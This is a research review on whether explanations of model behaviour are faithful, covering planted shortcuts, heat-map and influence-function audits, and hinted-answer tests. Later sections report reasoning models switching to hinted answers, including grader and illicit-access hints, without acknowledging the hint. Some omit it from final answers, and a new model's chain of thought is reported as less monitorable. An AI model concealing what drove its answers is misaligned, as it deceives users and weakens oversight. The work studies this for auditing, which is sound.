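Planted tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews, which are closer to the cues a model might pick up by accident. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 24,862 short excerpts from reviews. In 0.3% of them, they inserted the name of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. The test reviews came in three versions:

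| Review | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

(Accuracy in %.)

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of training reviews and matched the label in 80% of those reviews, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

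The known answer is less exact here than in the tests with made-up tokens, because the model also uses the rest of the review. A faithful explanation should usually give the name a high score, but it may also have to mark other words. The average loss of accuracy does not show how much the name mattered in any particular review.

Eshuijs and colleagues therefore examined how the model processes the name. They ran GPT-2 on a review with the "bad" actor and on the same review with a neutral name, then copied the activity of individual components from the second run into the first. Copying a few attention heads in the later layers changed the output most. These heads attended to the actor's name and pushed the model towards a label, using information that the first feed-forward layer and some later ones had added to the name. To test this account, the researchers took only the activity along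 this route from reviews with the "bad" actor and transferred it into reviews with a neutral name. This reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 points of accuracy lost on positive reviews and 11.4 of the 16.6 points gained on negative ones, so the route accounts for much of the shortcut, but not all.

Head-based token attribution (HTA) is an attribution method based on this finding. It scores a word by how much the relevant heads attend to it and how strongly the information they take from it favours one label. HTA and LIME separated the planted name from neutral names about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a larger gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold, and it runs the model only once, compared with 3,000 times for LIME. The comparison somewhat favours HTA, because its designers developed it by studying the same kind of cue.

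Switching off the heads that HTA identified provides independent support. It reduced the average loss from a misleading name from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than a point. But Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model that reads a sentence properly may store the result at the last token, such as a full stop, which HTA would then mark as important. HTA could therefore be misleading for an NLI model that does compare the two sentences.

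### Planted rules in larger language models

Similar tests on newer models often plant a whole decision rule. For *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to answer yes or no questions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named fields. Each version follows its own hidden rule, a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. Another language model, GPT-5.1, guesses the rule from ten of that version's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool. GPT-4.1 then applies the guessed rule to new cases.

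When GPT-5.1 saw only the ten examples, its predicted rules matched 75.0% of new decisions by models trained to give answers without explanations. Adding gradient scores raised this to 77.9%, and relevance patching, a related method, raised it to 79.7%. Tools that decode the model's internal activity into words or learned features, or trace circuits through it, gave no reliable improvement. Relevance patching helped more with naming the right fields, achieving an F1 of 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. F1 is a legitimate test of faithfulness here because it compares the fields in the predicted rule with those in the planted rule rather than with a human rationale.

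The gain in predicting decisions is modest. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples reached 77.1% without looking inside the model, although it had the advantage of being designed for the right kind of rule. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the models are small and the inputs artificial, but argue that tools that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That seems reasonable for rules of this kind.

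*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language models with a planted trigger linked to French output. Some internal features received high attribution scores because they helped produce the French text, but changing them did not control the trigger. So a feature can contribute to an answer without being the reason the model gave it. For this reason, the study uses attribution only as supporting evidence, alongside interventions.

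Researchers can also plant a cue in the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and compares the model's answers with and without it. The comparison shows whether the hint changed the answer to a particular question, which an average over a test set cannot show.

### How far the results carry over to real cues

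Planted cues are usually much more reliable than natural ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are only 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers use such cues by having a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspected cue while keeping the meaning, then measuring the change in the classifier's prediction. BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. In two film-review datasets, none of the suspected cues passed this test. The method provides something like a known answer for natural cues, as long as the rewriting changes nothing else that affects the classifier's prediction.

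Attribution scores may also be harder to interpret when a cue is weak. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted cues of varying strength in restaurant and business reviews and found that BERT's attribution scores for the cue words fell as the cues became less reliable. A faithful method should show this drop if the model relies on the cues less, but the drop also makes a weak shortcut stand out less from the surrounding words.

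Most of the tests on text classifiers use specific words as cues. Bastings and colleagues chose such cues because highlights can display them, whereas a reader could hardly recognise a rule about word overlap or grammar from a dozen highlighted words. Their tests, like those of Zhou and colleagues and Eshuijs and colleagues, also use single texts, so they don't show how well a method handles a cue split between a premise and a hypothesis. The code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI would suit such a test.

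Unlike natural cues such as "sleeping", made-up tokens are something people would never highlight, so researchers can use them to distinguish a faithful method from one that favours the words people notice.

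## Evidence from searching for unknown shortcuts: is disagreement a useful alarm?

Unlike a researcher who plants a cue, an auditor who receives a finished model does not know where a faithful explanation should point, and has to notice that something is wrong before testing for it. Human rationales could help because they record which words ought to matter. If a faithful explanation keeps marking other words, the auditor has a reason to investigate without having guessed the cue. This alarm is more useful the more often shortcuts cause visible disagreement and the less often sound models do.

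### Heat maps when nobody has named the cue

The most direct evidence comes from image models. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some models, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the cue's class. They classified a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

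The study tested three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods produced heat maps. TCAV, a concept-based method, measured how sensitive the model's prediction of a class was to a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions ranked the training images by their effect on a prediction.

To compare heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the bone-age models:

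| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag present: shortcut model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag present: normal model's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: shortcut model's map and normal model's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur present: shortcut model's map and a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

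All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, and none reliably marked the blur. The second row shows false alarms, where the methods also gave the tag a good deal of weight in models that did not use it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map resembled the tag slightly more in the normal model (0.76) than in the shortcut model (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps, but an auditor who saw a shaded tag could not safely conclude that the model relied on it.

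The third row comes closest to a real search, in which the auditor looks at ordinary images and hopes to notice odd explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps give no warning in this case, but their numbers are less clear. For three of the methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, two normal models might differ just as much, and an auditor usually has no normal model to compare with the one being checked.

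TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, they could not distinguish a shortcut model from a normal one. Influence functions had a similar limit. When the test image contained the cue, a shortcut model's top-ranked training images often did too, but the auditor first had to choose such a test image. Another common check measures the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image. This share rose when the model used the shortcut, which an auditor could easily mistake for a good sign.

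### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

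| Explanation shown | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who received a warning and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore doubt that these tools help in practice. Even without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one, but this is a weak signal because one point is not much on this scale. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the shortcut model one point higher, although they saw only its predictions.

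These participants had no human rationales to compare the explanations with, but an auditor of an NLI model has them. The auditor's test pairs also come from the same crowdworkers as the training data, so the cues will appear in them, which makes the task easier than looking for a hospital tag in images that have none. However, the cues are harder to recognize as shortcuts, because "sleeping" looks like a sensible word for an explanation to highlight in a contradiction, whereas a highlighted hospital tag looks wrong to anyone who knows what it is.

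### A classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reach a more favourable conclusion, mainly because they ask a different question. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether the model uses a shortcut. For each cue (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing.

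On two datasets of simple shapes, every kind of explanation scored above 0.5. Heat maps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. Scores on the second dataset were that high even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class that never had it in training. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing suspicious in those heat maps.

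They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simulation, they compared ideal heat maps, which always mark what the model uses, with heat maps of pure noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97, so the measure barely distinguished them. On their own measure, the ideal maps scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers from the earlier study, but it does not help an auditor much. The classifier was trained on 140 models already known to rely or not rely on that particular cue. The cue was "unknown" only in the sense that it could be missing from the image. A classifier that recognises models with a stripe shortcut may not recognise one with a watermark shortcut, and Cardozo and colleagues did not report testing this. The classifier may also have picked up other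 traces of training on altered images. Their results show that explanations contain information about shortcuts, and the user study suggests that people extract little of it unaided.

### Looking at the training examples

A heat map covers only the input that the model is labelling, whereas a shortcut comes from a pattern across the training data. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, look for that pattern at its source. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern models to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied them to NLI and gave each training example a score:

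influence = g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

The vector g_train describes how the loss on the training example changes with the model's parameters. g_test does the same for the test pair, using the label the model predicted. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means the model should become less confident in its prediction if it is retrained without that example. The formula avoids retraining the model once per example, but computing the scores still took about ten minutes per test pair with 10,000 training examples.

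The theory guarantees accurate scores only for models simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked BERT's scores by retraining it. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the highest scores lowered BERT's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%.

In one test pair, the premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly answered "entailment". Like the test pair, the most influential training pairs had premises and hypotheses that shared words, but they had nothing to do with managers or with active and passive verbs. In one, both sentences were "Because you're having fun". In another, "Inverse price caps" entailed "Inward caps on price". This suggests that the model may have got the right answer for the wrong reason.

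Han and colleagues then measured this pattern by fitting a curve for each test pair:

overlap = a × influence² + b × influence + c

If the training pairs that most influence the prediction, for or against, have the most overlap, a is large and positive. On HANS, where every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, a averaged 0.0033 and was almost the same whether the model answered "entailment" or not. On 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it was 0.0007. When the researchers added "not" to HANS hypotheses, a for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and a for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003, as one would expect if the two cues compete.

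They warn that finding an artifact in the influential examples does not prove that the model used it. HANS pairs have complete overlap, so any method that retrieves similar training pairs will tend to retrieve pairs with high overlap. The curve also requires the auditor to have thought of overlap already. Reading the influential examples can suggest a cue, but someone still has to notice it.

Han and colleagues also found that the words with the highest gradient scores were consistent with the influential examples for film reviews but not for NLI. They suggest that highlighting single words doesn't suit NLI well. Another possible reason is that they used gradient times input, which did badly on BERT when Bastings and colleagues tested it with planted cues.

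### Why a heat map hides word overlap

Suppose a model relies on word overlap and predicts that "The dog chased the cat" entails "The cat chased the dog". A faithful heat map must shade all ten words, since each contributes to the overlap. A model that properly compared who chased whom might produce a similar map. If a person highlighted "dog" and "cat" in both sentences, F1 would be 8/14, or 0.57, which is not alarming. Premise recall, which exposes a hypothesis-only cue, would be 1.

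In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) get around this with what they call training-feature attribution, which highlights words in the influential training examples. Training hypotheses usually contain some words that are not in their premise, so if only the shared words are highlighted, the overlap becomes visible.

They tested it on HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment, counting how often the top-ranked word of a retrieved training pair occurred in both of its sentences. The rate was 72 to 81% when they retrieved pairs by similarity to the test pair, against 17% for random choice. When they retrieved pairs by influence, it was 38 to 40%, only slightly more than the 32% they got from influential pairs without scoring the words. Much of the success may therefore come from retrieving pairs whose sentences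 share many words, and less from ranking the words.

### The dispute over "dragon" and "lizard"

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also planted a cue by adding "dragon" to positive film reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30% of the training set. Ordinary gradients ranked the planted word first in 12.1% of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5%. Their best combined method ranked it first in 99.0%.

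Bastings and colleagues attribute these low figures to averaged gradients. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged them partly because the mean shows whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. Using the L2 norm instead, Bastings and colleagues found their own single-token cue in 99% of reviews from the same dataset.

The objection is sound, but averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues still found the token in 41 to 43% of cases with averaged gradients. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the two groups planted their cues. "Dragon" appeared only in truly positive reviews, so the model could also get them right from words like "wonderful", and a faithful explanation might rank such a word first. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, the cue could contradict the review, so the model had to use it. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence against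 heat maps. The 99% figure is also weak evidence that the combined method identifies what the model used, because that method trains a simple classifier to tell the most similar training reviews from the least similar ones by their words. It could find "dragon" because the word is common in similar reviews, whether or not the model relied on it for the prediction.

### From a suspicion to a test

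The combined method is more convincing on real data, where Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested each suspected shortcut by editing the input. In a dataset of tweets labelled for hate speech, they collected the words that their methods marked most often in misclassified tweets, excluding terms from a list of hateful words. The remaining words included "@", "!", "you", "white" and "trash". Masking "you" changed the model's label in 13.6% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "white" did so in 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. An auditor would still have to judge whether these words are shortcuts, because "white trash" is an insult and a person might mark both of its words as evidence of hate speech.

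In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, they noticed that influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, for example "Is X the same as Y?". Rewriting test questions of this form as "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it did in 10% of cases. Rewriting them as "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it did so in only 23% of cases. A reader could not have inferred this second, serious failure from a heat map that marked "same", because a person would mark that word too.

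Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find planted words, using ten misclassified film reviews per task. The students could type in their own text to see how the model responded. They found 47.0% of the planted words with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with influential reviews alone, and most of them soon gave up on that last method. Nine people are too few to rank the methods firmly, but these were specialists who knew that the cue was a word, and they missed more than half even with the best method.

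### What a flag is worth

The value of an alarm also depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose that 10% of the models an auditor examines use a shortcut, and that disagreement with human rationales flags 80% of them and 30% of the rest. These rates are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 30% is easy to imagine, since a sound model can be flagged because of a poor attribution method or incomplete highlights. Of 1,000 models, 100 use a shortcut and 80 of those raise a flag. Among the other 900, 270 raise one too. The share of flagged models that use a shortcut is

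80 / (80 + 270) = 0.23

More than three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The result changes a great deal with the share of models that use a shortcut:

| Models that use a shortcut | Flagged models that use one | Unflagged models that use one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

The bottom row may better describe classifiers trained on SNLI. In that row, a flag adds little to what an auditor could already suspect from the training data. More than half of the unflagged models still use a shortcut, so the absence of a flag is not reassuring either.

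When shortcuts are rare, a second test helps more than a closer look at the same heat maps. If both tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent, 44% of the models flagged by both use a shortcut. Editing the input is a better second test than another attribution method, because attribution methods can share the same mistakes and so are often not independent enough.

### A procedure for auditing classifiers

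For an NLI classifier, an audit could go as follows:

1. **Validate the attribution method.** The auditor starts with the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend, using planted cues and a model of the same type. At least one cue should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. The auditor then inserts the same cues into inputs for a model that never learned them, to see how often the method marks them anyway. The two results give rough error rates for the method.
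2. **Compare explanations with human rationales.** This comparison should use pairs that the model labelled correctly, because the rationales justify the correct label. The auditor scores the premise and the hypothesis separately and also reads some pairs with high agreement, where a cue like "old" would be hidden.
3. **Form a hypothesis about the cue.** Useful leads include words that the explanations mark often and people rarely do, pairs with nothing marked in the premise, and patterns that recur in influential training examples. The hypothesis should be specific enough to fail, such as "the model answers 'contradiction' whenever the hypothesis contains 'sleeping'".
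4. **Edit the cue and watch the prediction.** One edit should keep the correct label and remove the cue, and another should keep the cue and change the correct label. Random edits of the same size serve as a control.

For the premise "Two dogs run across a field" and the hypothesis "Two dogs are sleeping in a field", the auditor could first replace "sleeping" with "lying still". The pair remains a contradiction, so a model that loses confidence probably relied on the word "sleeping". The auditor could then restore "sleeping" and change the premise to "Two dogs sleep in a field". The correct label is now entailment, and a model that still predicts "contradiction" is ignoring the premise. If the model handles both edits correctly across many pairs, the auditor can stop treating "sleeping" as the suspected shortcut and return to the third step, since the model may rely on a different cue.

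## Evidence from language models that explain themselves, and audits for hidden strategies

An auditor who suspects that a language model answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" could ask the model for its reasons instead of using a heat map. The model would probably write that dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time. That is a good reason for the label, but the model could write it whether or not it had compared the two verbs.

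### Why a human-like reason is weak evidence

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the plausibility of the reasons language models give for their answers to how the models are trained. The models learn from a vast amount of human text, and further training favours the responses that people prefer. Both stages make a model better at producing the reason a person would give, without checking whether that reason matches the computation behind the answer.

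Ju and colleagues made their concession for attribution methods that don't use human rationales, so it doesn't cover language models, which were trained on many reasons written by people.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model used the real evidence and that it used a cue. The model gives a human-like reason 95% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second. After reading such a reason, the auditor should believe that the model used the evidence with probability

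0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

which is hardly more than before. If an attribution method matches the human highlights 70% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, the same calculation gives 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 0.88.

The networks that Camburu and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone could rarely write a correct explanation, because they lacked the premise. A current language model can read the premise when it writes its reason, even if it didn't use the premise to choose the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that the model writes the reason by the same process as the answer, with no separate record of how it reached the answer, and that asking for a reason can change the answer.

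### The hinted-answer test

Researchers get around this by supplying a cause themselves. They add a hint to the question and look for it in the explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this version of the test:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
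4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = (switches with the hint acknowledged) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

The third step, confirming that the planted hint changed the answer, is important. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) criticises an older test that inserts a random word and counts the explanation as faithful whenever the prediction stays the same. In the paper's experiments with instruction-tuned models, the prediction stayed the same in 10 to 70% of cases. This shows that the models were robust to the inserted word, but not whether their explanations were faithful.

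The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young, they biased the example questions in a prompt, for instance by making the correct options follow a positional pattern, and found that models' answers shifted while their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. The model gave opposite answers depending on the order of the options, each with a reason that would look acceptable alone. It chose B when B meant "plausible", because throw-ins are common in football, and chose B again when the options were swapped and B meant "implausible", because midfielders don't usually take throw-ins.

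Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not evidence of a faithful one.

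### Rates for twelve models in 2026

Young tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that point to a target answer. Five add text to the prompt: a claim that a Stanford professor favours the target (sycophancy), a claim that the model chose it in an earlier conversation (consistency), tags containing an answer key (metadata), a claim that it is the automated grader's expected answer (grader), or a claim that someone obtained it through unauthorised access (unethical information). The sixth only reorders the options so that the target comes first.

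He measured acknowledgement in two ways. His main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge (%) | Acknowledged, pipeline (%) |
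|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The sycophancy hint has the highest rate in one column and the second-lowest in the other, probably because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. For example, a model might write "The professor believes it is C, but let me check" and then find an argument for C. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a reader would conclude that the model had worked out the answer independently. The stricter judge is therefore a better measure of whether an explanation gives the real cause.

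The rates also varied a great deal between models. Young ran a cruder keyword search separately on the reasoning and on the final answer that a user would see:

| Model | Sonnet judge | Pipeline | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
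| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

(Acknowledgement in %. The other four models scored between 56.3 and 62.8 with the Sonnet judge.)

Size explained little of this variation. Young interprets the gap between the last two columns as systematic suppression, but a short final answer would leave out the hint simply because it leaves out most things. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer doesn't learn about the hint.

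DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge applied a broader criterion. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a single percentage is weak evidence about the model alone.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and language models can change their answers after irrelevant changes to a prompt. His sixth hint, which reordered the options, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It moved the answer to the target in only 186 of about 6,000 runs (3%), compared with about 34% for the five text hints. So chance can't explain most of the switches, but it could matter for the consistency hint, which produced only 650 switches.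 If 186 of those were due to chance and the models rightly didn't attribute them to the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be 50% instead of 35.5%.

Newer proprietary models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the same finding to the safety overview. The decrease is relative to earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well a reader can detect a given behaviour from the model's reasoning. Reasoning can reveal that behaviour without being a complete account of the computation, so the decrease can't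 be compared directly with Young's percentages. It does suggest that more capable models won't necessarily give better accounts of themselves.

### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happened in a large network. On multi-step reasoning questions, many of the supposedly unfaithful chains of thought were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them for some models. With a higher token limit, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, so they attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits.

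Token limits probably don't explain Young's results. He allowed up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, and the median lengths were between 827 and 3,818. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the most and acknowledged 56.9% of the hints, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote about a quarter as much and acknowledged 84.9%.

Zaman and Srivastava's other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that a hint can change the answer through the chain of thought even when the text never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C and then answer C because of that argument. The text would be part of the cause, but a reader would not learn why the argument favoured C from the start, which is what an auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know.

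Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue the opposite, that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They want researchers to verify chains of thought by other means and to report the results next to any claim based on them. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would still use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful and also recommend additional tests.

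One such test changes the chain of thought. Agarwal and colleagues report that Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning, and the model may have reached it beforehand. The results varied considerably between tasks.

Explanations can also change when the decision does not. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had language models compare two summaries, one written by a language model and one by an older program. They kept the summaries the same but showed the correct source labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge or no label. They report that the models' stated reasons shifted substantially towards the label even in cases where the verdict stayed the same. Verdicts and reasons were more stable when the models had to write down their evidence, with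 quotations, before stating a preference.

### Evidence that plausible reasons are also more faithful

Yeo and colleagues offer some evidence against the view that plausibility tells us little. They used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another, to compare what influenced a model's answer with what influenced its explanation. In e-SNLI, they first edited words that people had highlighted in the premise so that the label flipped. In one example, a room's blue curtains became red. They then ran the model on the edited pair and restored its original activity at one word and one layer at a time:

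effect = (probability of the original output after restoring) − (probability of that output on the edited input)

This produces one table of effects for the answer and another for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 when the effects have the same relative sizes in both. For example, if restoring "blue" and "curtains" raises the answer's probability by 0.6 and 0.2, and the explanation's by 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1.

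Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma-2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 100 examples per task. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the explanations on six criteria, with human explanations for reference. Plausibility correlated positively with the patching score on e-SNLI, and more strongly on ComVE, a set of sentences that do or don't conflict with common sense. They urge caution because the sample was small.

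The correlation appears to be across whole models. Larger and instruction-tuned models tended to do better on both measures, but that pattern doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations by the same model is more likely to be faithful. The e-SNLI test also starts from words that people highlighted in the premise and leaves out neutral pairs, so it is poorly suited to finding a hypothesis-only cue.

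The score also doesn't account for what the explanation claims. In the curtain pair, the premise mentions blue curtains and the hypothesis mentions red ones. One model correctly answered that the hypothesis does not follow, but falsely explained that the premise gives no information about the colour. This explanation scored 0.74. Another model's explanation mentioned the blue curtains, though in a muddled way, and scored 0.14. An answer and an explanation can depend on the same words even when the explanation misreports the role those words played.

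### Can the explanation predict the model's other answers?

If an explanation describes how a model works, it should help a reader predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to the first question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and predicted that model's answer to the second. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

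| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, from an attribution method | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential words, from the same method | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The explanation a model writes after answering, which is what most people get when they ask it why, helped very little. Fluent wording also helped little, with a gain of only about two points when another language model rewrote the attribution results as a smooth sentence.

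Reasoning written in advance probably produced the large gains in the first row mostly by giving information about the passage, such as the fact that it never mentions the subject of the question, rather than by revealing how the model works. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it added 18.2 points on average. Those models' own reasoning added 20.3, so only about two points depended on having the right model's reasoning.

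### How much credit should a written reason get?

The 2026 position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* is about language models that explain people's decisions, not their own answers. Its main distinction, between giving a plausible rationale for a decision and identifying what produced it, applies to both. The paper proposes that researchers state which cause they claim to have found and show that their evidence could not have come from a system that merely predicts well and then adds a persuasive story.

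This suggests a simple control for a model's explanation of its own answer. A second model receives only the question and the first model's answer, and writes a reason for that answer. If readers find the two reasons equally convincing, the plausibility of the original is no evidence that it gives the actual cause of the answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* agrees that convincing explanations may be unfaithful, but it also questions the tests used to measure faithfulness. Most of these tests change the input and measure how the output changes. But language models can give different answers to the same prompt, change their answers because of a missing comma, and answer from memory after the relevant words are removed. Unnatural inputs may also trigger refusals or contain patterns that the model can exploit. The paper concludes that current tests do not suit self-explanations and that researchers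 should also ask whether an explanation helps people decide and act.

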